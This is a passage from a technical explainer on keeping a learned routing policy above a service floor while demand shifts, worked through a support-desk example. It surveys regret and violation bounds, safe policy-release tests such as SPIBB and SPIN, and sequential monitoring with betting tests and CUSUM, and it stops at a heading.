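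cancelling violation = sum of (c − service)

positive violation = sum of max(0, c − service)

The cancelling violation lets an hour above the floor make up for an hour below it, while the positive violation ignores any surplus. Over the desk's ordinary five-hour cycle, the cancelling violation is zero, but the positive violation grows by 0.12 every cycle for as long as the desk runs, an average shortfall of 24 customers an hour. The 60% policy avoids this at the usual mix because its expected service is 0.90 in every hour.

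*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) defends the cancelling count, which lets surpluses offset shortfalls, with the example of supply chains and energy systems, where supply needs to match demand only over the long run. That makes sense when something can store the surplus, such as a battery. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) argues for the positive count, which adds up only the shortfalls, because avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash.

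A person refused help is in the second situation, since better service for other people next week does nothing for them. Positive violation therefore better reflects their interests. But it still counts group averages, so it misses anyone refused help in an hour when overall service was 0.90.

### Variation budgets and restarts

The other standard measure is regret, the total reward lost compared with a benchmark policy. Researchers divide time into T episodes, such as days, and look for algorithms whose regret and violation grow more slowly than T, so the average of each per episode shrinks towards zero.

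This is impossible if the environment changes completely every day, so most guarantees depend on a variation budget B, the total of all changes from one episode to the next. At the desk, a lasting shift from 20% to 40% hard requests adds 0.4 to B, because the shares of hard and easy requests each change by 0.2. If the mix switched between these two levels every day for a year, B would be about 146.

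To cope with outdated data, an algorithm can restart its estimates every L episodes. Short periods leave too little data, which costs about T/√L in total. Long periods mix old conditions with new ones, which costs up to about LB. The two costs balance when

L = (T/B)^(2/3)

and each is then T^(2/3)B^(1/3). Leaving out constants, the desk would restart about every 94 days if one lasting shift occurred in a year, and every two days if the mix switched daily. A sliding window, which drops the oldest day as each new one arrives, does the same job more gradually. If the daily switching follows the calendar, the operator can avoid much of the problem by giving the policy the day of the week.

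Ding and Lavaei prove bounds of this form for both regret and cancelling violation. They compare each episode's reward with that of the best policy meeting the floor in that episode. Their algorithm restarts periodically, and it must know the budget in advance, including how much the best policy itself changes. It also needs one of two further facts about the constraint:

- **A known margin γ.** Strict feasibility holds with a margin of at least γ in every episode. Regret and violation then both grow as T^(2/3)B^(1/3)/γ when the numbers of situations and actions are small. At the desk's usual mix, γ is 0.04, so the bounds are 25 times what they would be with a margin of 1.
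- **Known local budgets.** The algorithm knows how much the constraint will vary between one restart and the next, and some policy meets the floor in every episode. Regret can then grow as T^(2/3) if violation grows as T^(5/6), or both can grow as T^(3/4).

For problems with too many situations to list, their method assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and both bounds grow as T^(3/4).

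*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that guarantees zero cancelling violation. The algorithm keeps tables of estimated future reward and service for each action, and sets the weight on service with a virtual queue that tracks accumulated shortfall. At each restart it clears the tables, which describe the old environment, but keeps the queue. It also aims for service slightly above the floor.

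The tradeoff is higher regret, which grows as T^(4/5)B^(1/3). Halving the average loss takes 32 times as many episodes, compared with eight times as many when regret grows as T^(2/3). If the budget is unknown, a second algorithm tries different guesses and learns which works best. Regret then grows as T^(8/9)B^(1/3), and halving the average loss takes 512 times as many episodes.

The zero-violation result also requires, among other conditions, strict feasibility and a T of at least e^(1/δ), where δ is the margin over the floor. If each request at the desk counts as an episode, δ is 0.04 and T must be at least 72 billion requests, which would take the desk more than 8,000 years. Zero violation is therefore possible in principle, but the desk can't use this result as a guarantee.

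### Guarantees without cancelling

Stradi and colleagues (2024) prove that their algorithm can keep both regret and positive violation to the order of √T + C. The corruption C is the total distance, summed over episodes, between each episode's average rewards and constraint scores and the single fixed set of values that makes this total smallest. The algorithm widens its margins of error in proportion to C. If C is unknown, a master procedure runs several copies of the algorithm with different guesses of C and chooses among them.

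Corruption is a suitable measure for brief disturbances, but a variation budget is better for lasting ones. Suppose the full handler's success with hard requests falls from 90% to 80%. If the drop lasts five days in a year, C is 0.5. If it starts halfway through a period and lasts to the end, C grows in proportion to the length of the period, and the bound no longer shows the average violation shrinking. The same lasting change would add to the variation budget only once. This work also assumes that transition probabilities stay fixed, so it does not directly cover a change in who sends requests.

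*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) bounds violation without requiring strict feasibility. If constraint scores come from one fixed distribution, regret and positive violation both grow as √T, even if rewards change arbitrarily. Such a guarantee would cover the rise in upgrade costs, and also the floor of 0.90 on hard requests alone, which the desk can meet but not exceed.

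The same algorithm handles constraints that change arbitrarily, but its guarantees are weaker. When accumulated violation is larger than chance would explain, it gives recent observations more weight, much like shortening a sliding window. Violation still grows only as √T, but now a later surplus can offset an earlier shortfall. The algorithm guarantees only a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward possible without the floor, where ρ is the margin above the floor that a policy can keep in every episode and in every situation it meets. At the desk, the full handler satisfies exactly 90% of hard requests, which leaves no margin, so ρ and the guaranteed share are both zero. Even a margin of 0.04 would guarantee less than 4% of that reward.

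| Work and setting | Regret | Violation | Can a surplus cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, known budget and margin | T^(2/3)B^(1/3)/γ | T^(2/3)B^(1/3)/γ | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, known budget | T^(4/5)B^(1/3) | 0 for very large T | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | T^(8/9)B^(1/3) | 0 for very large T | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues (2024) | √T + C | √T + C | No |
| Stradi and colleagues (2025), fixed constraint distribution | √T | √T | No |
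| Stradi and colleagues (2025), arbitrary constraints | √T, measured against a share of the best reward | √T | Yes |

The regret figures in the table cannot be used to rank the algorithms, because they are measured against different benchmarks. Ding and Lavaei, and Wei and colleagues, measure regret against a policy that may change every episode but must meet the floor in each. Stradi and colleagues (2024) measure it against one fixed policy that meets the limits on average over the whole period.

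### What no algorithm can guarantee

That last benchmark cannot be met when constraints can change arbitrarily. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved this in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* with a small game. In each round a player chooses an action, an opponent makes the round calm or busy, and the player's average penalty must end at or below zero.

| | Calm round | Busy round |
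|---|---|---|
| Thrifty action | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Careful action | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

If no more than half the rounds turn out to be busy, a player who was always thrifty meets the limit and earns 1 per round. The opponent exploits this by repeating two steps:

1. Make rounds busy until the player has been thrifty in no more than three quarters of all rounds so far.
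2. Make the same number of rounds calm.

If the player stays thrifty, the busy rounds continue forever and the player breaks the limit. If the player becomes careful, exactly half the rounds so far have been busy at the end of each calm spell. In hindsight, always being thrifty would have earned 1 per round by then, but this player has been thrifty in at most 7/8 of the rounds and has earned at most 7/8 per round. This gap of at least 1/8 per round recurs at the end of every calm spell, however long the game lasts.

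The support desk faces the same dilemma in a busy spell. If an easy spell follows, the desk spends least by accepting poor service now and making up for it later, but if the busy spell lasts, it has to spend more right away. Faster measurement does not resolve this. *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (2022) proves that the impossibility remains even if the algorithm sees the current reward and constraint before it acts, because it still does not know the future.

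Despite this result, the player can always keep the average within the limit, and so maintain the floor, by accepting less reward, as long as every mix of rounds has some response that meets the limit. Mannor and colleagues also work out how much reward the player can still guarantee. In their game, it is 1 − q per round, where q is the share of busy rounds, or 0.5 instead of 1 when half the rounds are busy.

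Researchers can also choose an easier benchmark. Leith and Iosifidis note that most work on changing constraints compares the algorithm with a fixed action that meets every constraint at every moment, a benchmark that is often easy to beat. If 40% of the desk's requests are hard on one day a month, the robust policy, which meets the floor every day, costs 1.70 per request on average. A fixed policy that must meet the floor only on average over the month upgrades 62% of hard requests and costs 1.51. An algorithm that costs 1.60 would beat the robust policy but not the monthly-average one.

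Leith and Iosifidis propose a benchmark between the two, a fixed action whose running average meets the constraint at every point in the period. Their algorithm's regret against this benchmark and its cancelling violation both grow only as √T. One of their conditions is that some fixed action keeps the running average inside the limit by a constant margin after an initial period. At the desk, upgrading every hard request would meet this condition in any month when the full handler had enough room.

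## Testing a new policy before it replaces the old one

Raising λ makes a policy spend more on improvements it can already identify. It therefore did not help the desk that misclassified 100 hard requests an hour as simple, or the desk whose policy was trained without examples of a full handler. In such cases the operator has to retrain the policy on recent records and replace the version in use.

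Replacing the policy carries its own risk. When λ moves the wrong way, later measurements usually lead to a correction, but a badly trained policy stays in use until someone notices and withdraws it. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes point out that this can take a long time when the software runs on many separate devices, or when outcomes take years to appear. Training also tends to pick policies that were lucky. If 20 candidates all have a true service level of 0.90 and the developer measures each on its own 1,000 requests, the highest measured level will typically be about 0.918.

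### The release test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed a test that limits this risk. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and the probability that the procedure returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. For a service floor, it works like this:

1. Split the records of past requests into a training part and a test part. Thomas and colleagues put one fifth in the first and four fifths in the second.
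2. Search the training part for one candidate, the best policy among those predicted to pass the test.
3. Use the test part to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's service.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at or above the floor. Otherwise report that there is no solution and keep the old policy.

The data are split because a policy can pass a test by luck. If the developer tried two policies on the same test data and released whichever passed, the chance of a mistake could rise from δ to 2δ, and searching through thousands of policies would make the test worthless.

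The risk of accepting a bad policy accumulates over repeated releases. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects the bound on accepting a bad policy at least once in k rounds from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the bound for each test. A desk that retrains every month and tests at 5% can therefore guarantee only that its risk over a year is at most 60%. To keep the yearly bound at 5%, it would have to run each test at about 0.4%.

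*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) extended the test to problems with several limits. With k limits, the method tests each one at an error rate of δ/k and releases the candidate only if it passes every test, which keeps the total risk at δ. Berducci and Grosu tried it on a simulated cart that must balance a pole near a target, with five runs per setting. When the learning rate was ten times too high, the number of safety violations swung widely under ordinary training, while the tested version improved steadily. At a good learning rate, the tested version was slower. The algorithm keeps training and retesting on the same test data until a candidate passes, which leaves a gap in the proof because the error rate is adjusted for the number of limits but not for the repeated attempts.

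### What confidence costs in data

Suppose the candidate itself has handled n requests, for example in a trial on part of the traffic. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent outcomes between 0 and 1, gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true service ≥ measured service − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.039 for 1,000 requests and 0.012 for 10,000, so ten times the data makes it only about three times smaller.

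| Requests observed | Margin | Measured service needed to clear 0.90 | Cost per request of a candidate that passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.939 | No policy passes that often |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.912 | 1.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.904 | 1.52 |

The cheapest policy that meets the floor, at 1.48 per request, will almost never pass, because its true service level is exactly 0.90 and subtracting any margin puts the bound below the floor. The desk therefore has to release a policy with better service than the floor requires, and the last column shows what that costs. With 1,000 requests, even the policy that upgrades every hard request passes only a little more than half the time.

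Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it allows for the most variable outcomes possible. If the desk instead assumes that the measured average follows a bell curve, as Student's t-test does, the margin for 1,000 requests shrinks from 0.039 to about 0.016. Thomas and colleagues compared three bounds on artificial data with a long upper tail, repeating the test 100,000 times at each sample size. Their own bound, which doesn't assume a bell curve, was never wrong. This made it far more cautious than necessary, since the permitted error rate was 5%. The t-test was wrong less than 5% of the time on small samples and approached 5% as the sample grew. A third method, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies, was wrong about 5% of the time at every sample size, but it comes with no strict guarantee.

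### Estimating service from the old policy's records

A trial exposes customers to an untested policy. The alternative is to estimate what the candidate would have done from requests that the old policy handled. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a lower confidence bound for this case. It relies on importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded outcome by

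candidate's probability of the action taken / old policy's probability of that action

Records from the 60% policy can be used to estimate the service level of a candidate that upgrades every hard request. Each hard request that went to the full handler gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and each one that went to the cheap handler gets zero. Simple requests keep a weight of 1 because both policies treat them alike. In a typical hour, 108 of the 120 customers with upgraded hard requests are satisfied, and weighting raises that count to 180. Adding the 760 satisfied customers with simple requests gives 940 out of 1,000, which is the candidate's true service level.

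The estimate is right on average but less certain, because a few outcomes now count for more than one request each. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible value, so it becomes 0.065 for 1,000 requests and 0.020 for 10,000. If the old policy had upgraded only 5% of hard requests, the weight would be 20, and reaching a margin of 0.04 would take about 374,000 requests, or 16 days of traffic.

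The bound that Thomas and colleagues use is much less affected by rare large weights. It depends mainly on how much the weighted outcomes vary, and it caps the largest ones. Capping can only lower an average of positive numbers, so a lower bound on the capped average also holds for the uncapped one. In the same example, it would reach a margin of 0.04 with about 25,000 requests, roughly a day's traffic. No bound helps if the old policy never took an action that the candidate would take, because the records then contain no outcomes for that action to reweight.

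When a case takes several decisions, the test multiplies their weights together. If the candidate is 1.67 times as likely as the old policy to take each of ten recorded actions, the outcome gets a weight of about 165. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data such tests need can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

Weighting each request separately also assumes that one request doesn't affect another, which is false when requests compete for places. At 4,000 requests an hour, the 60% policy just fits within the full handler's 500 places, so its records show no overload. Reweighting those records gives an estimate of 0.94 for the policy that upgrades all hard requests, but that policy would overfill the handler and deliver only 0.8725. More data would make the desk more confident in the wrong figure, so the operator has to check separately how many places the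 candidate policy would use.

### Copying the old policy where records are thin

The release test accepts or rejects a whole policy. A different approach restricts training, so that the new policy departs from the old one only where there is enough evidence. Laroche and colleagues call it safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The baseline is the old policy, and the rule is

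new probability of an action = old probability, if the records contain that action in that situation fewer than N times

The probability that remains goes to whichever well-recorded action has the best estimated value.

Suppose the desk has occasionally sent hard requests to a third handler, a specialist. Of the last 1,000 hard requests, 20 went to the specialist, and 19 of those customers were satisfied. Ordinary training might then send every hard request to the specialist, even though a handler with a true success rate of 78% would do at least that well about one time in twenty. With N set at 50, SPIBB keeps sending 2% of hard requests to the specialist and chooses between the cheap and full handlers for the rest.

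The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy performs no worse than the old one minus an amount ζ. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, restate it as

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − estimated improvement

Here S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, V is the largest possible total reward, and γ is the discount factor. The formula shows that a higher threshold N is safer, but the guarantee it gives is very weak. In the smallest test that Laroche and colleagues ran, with 25 situations, four actions and γ = 0.95, a threshold of 20 gives a first term of about 128, even though no policy can earn more than 1.

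The experiments by Laroche and colleagues are better evidence. In one, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid moves in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible one 0.6. They generated 100,000 random datasets and looked at the average result and the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary training improved on the old policy on average, but its worst runs were disastrous, sometimes even with large datasets, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them. They also tested a variant of SPIBB that can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but never raise it. This variant scored above the old policy even in the worst 1% of runs. It also did better than the original rule in most tests, though the proof doesn't cover it.

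They also trained a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter from 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. Ordinary training produced a policy significantly worse than the old one. With a threshold of at least 8, SPIBB improved both the average and the worst 10% of runs. They then changed the amount of random noise in the simulator, kept the old policy, and retrained on data from the changed simulator. SPIBB still safely improved on the old policy when noise rose, which is encouraging for an operator who retrains after a shift with records from the new conditions.

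Two later versions relax the rule. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the fixed threshold with a budget that lets the new policy change the probability of an uncertain action slightly, or that of a well-understood action a lot. Simão and colleagues studied cases where people made the old decisions, so the exact probabilities are unknown. They estimate these probabilities from how often each action appears in the records. This weakens the guarantee somewhat, but they report little loss in performance.

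Suppose the developer of the desk that mistook hard requests for simple ones finds a way to recognise the 100 new requests an hour. SPIBB would still send them to the cheap handler, because the old policy sent them all there and left no examples of them getting full handling. The desk would have to collect those examples first. At the exploration rate of a language-model router after a million requests, it would give full handling to about one new request every three hours, so reaching a threshold of 50 examples would take about a week.

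### No worse than before, or above the floor

SPIBB compares the new policy with the old one on a single score, so a policy that cuts costs could pass even if service falls. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires the new policy to look at least as good as the old one on each objective separately, in every situation. The user's weights determine only what to improve within those limits.

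The experiment used 100 random grids with pits to avoid and allowed a failure rate of 10%. A new policy failed if it did worse than the old one on either speed or pit avoidance. Training on the weighted sum often produced policies that failed, regardless of the amount of data. Adding the separate checks without allowing for uncertainty still led to frequent failures on small datasets. The SPIBB version and a version of the release test both kept the failure rate under 10%.

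A second test used hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors rarely gave.

| Policy trained for survival only | Estimated survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary training | 97.7 | 27.6 |
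| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |

The large gain from ordinary training is an estimate from old records, and there is good reason to doubt it. The survival-only policy recommended drugs that raise blood pressure in 562 of the 722 patient states in which doctors usually gave none. The safe version gained very little. With equal weights on both objectives, it gained much more, but so did ordinary training. Satija and colleagues say such a fortunate choice of weights is rare. They also warn that none of these policies is ready for use on patients.

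A rule that protects every objective can prevent a service with no waste left to cut from changing its policy. The support desk's two objectives are cost and service level. Upgrading more hard requests costs more, and upgrading fewer lowers the service level, so the rule forbids both, including the change the desk needs after the mix of requests shifts.

A guarantee of "no worse than before" is also the wrong one when the old policy is already failing. With 40% hard requests, the 60% policy delivers 0.85, and a replacement could match that and still miss the floor. Satija and colleagues describe a version for a fixed limit, in which the algorithm can promise a level c only if

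c ≤ old policy's service + estimated improvement − error allowance

and must otherwise report that it found no solution. Upgrading every hard request would raise service from 0.85 to 0.93, an improvement of 0.08. The desk can then promise 0.90 only if the error allowance is at most 0.03.

### When demand moves after the test

All these guarantees apply to the demand that produced the records. A candidate that upgrades 80% of hard requests delivers a service level of 0.92 at the usual mix, and with 10,000 directly observed requests it passes the test almost every time. But by the service formula for a changed mix, it falls below the floor once more than a third of requests are hard. Testing it on a million requests from the old mix would narrow the interval around 0.92 but would not show how it performs under a different mix. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only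 approximate when conditions change, and note that companies commonly retrain advertising systems every day for this reason.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, replaced the question of how well the candidate would have done in the past with a forecast of how well it will do. Their method, SPIN, has five steps:

1. For each past period, such as a day, estimate by importance weighting how the candidate would have performed.
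2. Fit a trend to those estimates. The method uses a sum of waves of different lengths, which can follow seasonal patterns.
3. Extend the trend to the period in which the candidate would be in use.
4. Put a confidence interval around the forecast. To do this, the method randomly flips the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the trend, fits the trend again, and repeats this many times to see how much the forecast moves.
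5. Do the same for the existing safe policy, and replace it only if the candidate's lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound.

For a service floor, the operator would compare the candidate's lower bound with 0.90 instead. Suppose the share of hard requests at the desk has risen by one point a day for ten days, from 21% to 30%. A candidate that upgrades 80% of them would have averaged 0.912 over those days. A test that pools the ten days has 240,000 requests and a margin of about 0.003, so it passes the candidate. But the daily estimates fall steadily, and extending their trend in a straight line gives 0.8945 a week later, when 37% of requests will be hard. The forecasting test therefore rejects this candidate. It would pass one that upgrades every hard request, which should still deliver 0.93.

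A forecast is less precise than an average of the same data. For a straight line fitted to ten days of records, the typical error of a forecast one week ahead is about four times that of the pooled average.

### How well forecasting worked

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on two simulations. In one, a system recommends products to a user whose interests change with the seasons, and in the other, a system adjusts the insulin dose of a patient whose sensitivity to insulin drifts. They set the confidence level at 95% and varied the speed of change from 0 (no change) to 3. To avoid favoring any method, they averaged each one's results over 1,000 parameter settings.

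The table shows how often each method put a policy in place that was worse than the safe one in the recommendation task.

| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes demand stays constant did worst when demand changed slowly. Slow change leaves the estimates steady enough for the test to pass policies that are about to become worse, whereas fast change makes them vary so much that the test seldom passes any new policy and the old one stays in place. The problem therefore matters to an operator even when demand is changing only gradually.

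When nothing was changing (speed 0), SPIN's average improvement over the safe policy was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. At speed 1, SPIN's improvement was 0.28, compared with 0.12. At the higher speeds, SPIN's failure rate rose slightly above the intended 5%. The theory permits this because the interval is exactly right only as the number of past periods grows without limit. In the insulin simulation, where performance did not exactly follow the assumed kind of trend, SPIN still kept failures near 5%, and its gains were about the same as the ordinary test's.

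### The smooth-change assumption and a sudden surge

SPIN assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth trend that the chosen waves can describe. Chandak and colleagues first considered a weaker assumption, that the environment changes only a little from one period to the next. They proved that this limits how much performance can change per period, but the limit is too loose to make forecasts useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, a change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities allows performance to change by nearly ten times the largest single reward. They therefore made the assumption about performance itself.

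The paper states that the method does not apply to jumps. Suppose the desk's records show 20% hard requests every day for a month, and the candidate that upgrades 80% of them scores 0.92 throughout. The forecast is 0.92 with a narrow interval, and the candidate passes. The next morning a faulty software update doubles the share of hard requests, and service drops to 0.89. The operator could not have predicted this from the records, and so also needs alarms that keep running after release.

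The forecast remains unreliable for a while after a jump. A straight line fitted to eight days at 0.92 and two at 0.89 predicts 0.898 for the next day and 0.881 a week after the last record, even though service is steady at 0.89. Discarding the records from before the jump would fix the trend but leave the desk with two days of data instead of ten.

SPIN assumes that past actions do not affect how conditions change, but during a surge in load, the desk's own upgrades determine when the full handler runs out of places. Records from quiet weeks contain no examples of this, so neither the trend nor the importance weights can show how the candidate would perform when it happens.

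### Testing for a range of group shares

If the operator can name the groups whose shares may change, and say by how much, it can build the shift into the test without forecasting it. Giguere and colleagues proposed tests that hold under a stated change in group shares in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022). The idea is simple to apply to the desk. It finds a lower bound for each group separately, then combines the bounds using the worst shares in the stated range:

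service ≥ (1 − q) × bound for simple requests + q × bound for hard requests

where q is the share of hard requests. Suppose a candidate that upgrades every hard request has directly handled 10,000 requests, 2,000 of them hard, and satisfied 95% of customers with simple requests and 90% of those with hard ones. Testing each group at 97.5% keeps the total error at 5%. Hoeffding's margins are then 0.015 and 0.030, and the bounds are 0.935 and 0.870. If the operator states that hard requests may make up anything from 10% to 40% of the total, the worst case is 40%, where service is at least 0.909. The candidate passes for the whole range. By the same formula it would pass for shares up to about 53%, but at 1,000 requests an hour the full handler runs out of places at 50%.

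This test is stricter than the ordinary one. The robust policy, which upgrades 85% of hard requests, delivers exactly 0.90 when 40% of requests are hard. With the same amount of data, its lower bound at that mix would be 0.879, and the desk would have to reject it. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the hard requests, which were a fifth of the data but are two fifths of the worst-case mix.

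The result also depends on satisfaction staying the same within each group. If the new hard requests are harder than the old ones, or the full handler gets worse, the bound of 0.870 no longer applies. Splitting the groups more finely would catch some of these changes but would also widen the margins.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) apply a similar idea to single predictions in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. They define a predictor as fair if its predictions stay stable when the make-up of protected groups changes. Their guarantees hold across a range of group shares, so nobody needs to know in advance which shares will occur in use. However, stable predictions do not ensure a minimum level of service, because a predictor that served every group equally badly could still be stable.

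## Detecting that service has fallen

A release test covers only the demand in its records and any range of shifts the operator specified. If a faulty software update doubles the share of hard requests overnight, the 60% policy keeps running at a service level of 0.85 until somebody notices. An operator can set up a dashboard that turns red when recent satisfaction looks too low, but the usual setup produces constant false alarms.

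### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

If service has not fallen, a single significance test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of giving a false alarm. Suppose the support desk's true service is exactly 0.90 and the dashboard tests each hour's results separately. The chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.95²⁴, or 29%, so on most days the dashboard turns red at least once although nothing has changed.

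Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect in a setting where one language model, the judge, scores another's answers. A common way to check the judge is to compare its scores with human scores over a rolling window, repeating a test at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. This method raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found the same problem in simulated data. When they repeated a test designed for a single check as the data came in, its error rate soon exceeded the intended 10%.

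Dividing the 5% among the checks, with a smaller share for each later check, makes the test needlessly slow to detect a real fall. This is because the division doesn't account for successive checks reusing most of the same data.

### A test built from bets

A sequential test allows the operator to look after every request. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that service is at least 0.90. The gambler starts with 1, and after each labelled request, meaning one whose outcome the desk knows,

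wealth ← wealth × (1 + b(0.90 − s))

where s is 1 for a satisfied customer and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the outcome. With b at 0.56, a satisfied customer multiplies the wealth by 0.944 and a dissatisfied one multiplies it by 1.5. If true service is 0.90, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.944 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1, so the game is fair. If service is better than that, the gambler loses on average.

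The desk raises the alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. In a fair or losing game, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 20 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in such a game. This bound, called Ville's inequality, covers all future checks, so checking more often does not push the chance of a false alarm above α.

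Now suppose service falls to 0.85. The logarithm of wealth grows on average by

0.85 × ln 0.944 + 0.15 × ln 1.5 = 0.0122

per labelled request, and it has to reach ln 20, which is 3.0. That takes about 245 labelled requests, and no other bet grows faster at this service level. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 210. If the desk learns the outcome of only 2% of requests, 245 labels correspond to about 12,000 requests, or half a day. In that time the shortfall leaves about 600 too few satisfied customers.

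Small falls take much longer to detect. At 5,000 requests an hour, service is 0.89, and the test needs about 5,500 labelled requests to detect the fall even with the best bet size. A bet of 0.56 would probably never detect it, because wealth tends to shrink with that bet whenever service is above about 0.876. Since the operator does not know the size of the fall in advance, practical tests set each bet from past outcomes, as Li does, or divide the starting wealth among several bet sizes.

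### Good spells and restarts

After a period of good service, a betting test takes longer to detect a fall because its wealth must first recover. Suppose an easy mix of requests keeps service at 0.925 for 1,000 labelled requests, about two days at the desk. The test's wealth shrinks to less than a billionth of its starting value. If service then falls to 0.85, the alarm takes about 2,080 labelled requests instead of 245, or more than four days instead of half a day.

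CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by restarting the bet whenever wealth is below 1:

wealth ← factor × max(wealth, 1)

where the factor is the one in the betting rule. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses wealth + 1 in place of the maximum, which amounts to starting a new bet at every request and adding up the results.

Restarts weaken the guarantee because they keep giving the gambler new money, so a false alarm will come eventually. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that with a threshold of 1/α, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. A threshold of 20 therefore guarantees an average wait of only 20 labelled requests, or one hour at the desk. To guarantee an average of at least a year, the desk needs a threshold of 175,200. The 1/α threshold can be far higher than CUSUM requires, but finding a lower one takes good knowledge of normal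 conditions. When that knowledge is lacking, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, which detects a change sooner than CUSUM at the same threshold.

The desk can also keep the original 5% guarantee by dividing a single starting unit among all the restarts. It could begin a new bet each day, with a stake of 1/(d(d + 1)) on day d so that the stakes never add up to more than 1, and raise the alarm when total wealth reaches 20. However, detection gets slower as the stakes shrink.

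| Test | Guarantee on false alarms | Labelled requests to detect 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| One bet, service falls at once | At most a 5% chance, ever | 245 |
| One bet, service falls after the easy spell | At most a 5% chance, ever | 2,080 |
| New bet each day, service falls on day 100 | At most a 5% chance, ever | 1,000 |
| New bet each day, service falls on day 1,000 | At most a 5% chance, ever | 1,370 |
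| CUSUM with a threshold of 175,200 | A year or more between them on average | 990 |

The approach does not need a probability model of normal service. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. Their test detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), tests of this family are the first with a proven limit on the frequency of false alarms for many problems of this kind.

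### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

Many earlier monitors looked for any change in the incoming data. That leads to alarms about changes that do no damage, such as an easier mix of requests. Podkopaev and Ramdas started the line of work that tests for damage directly. Their procedure has three steps:

1. From labelled records made before release, calculate an upper confidence bound on the old error rate.
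2. After each new outcome or batch of outcomes, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since release. This bound must hold at all times at once, as the betting test does.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance that the operator has chosen.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. With a service floor, the operator can skip the first step and compare the lower bound on dissatisfaction with a fixed limit of 0.10. The method assumes that outcomes are independent and lie within a known range. It allows demand to keep drifting, but this requires a different bound, because the betting bound assumes a constant rate.

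In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then fed it distorted images. They treated a ten-point rise in the error rate as harmful. Moving the digits within the image looked mildest to the human eye, but it was the only distortion that consistently set off the alarm. In simulations, tests with bounds that adapt to the variability of the data caught harmful shifts sooner than a test based on Hoeffding's inequality.

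Because the method tracks the average since release, a period of good service also delays detection of a later fall. If the desk averaged 0.925 over 1,000 labelled requests and then dropped to 0.85, it would take another 500 labelled requests for the overall average to fall to 0.90.

### Detecting a fall without labels

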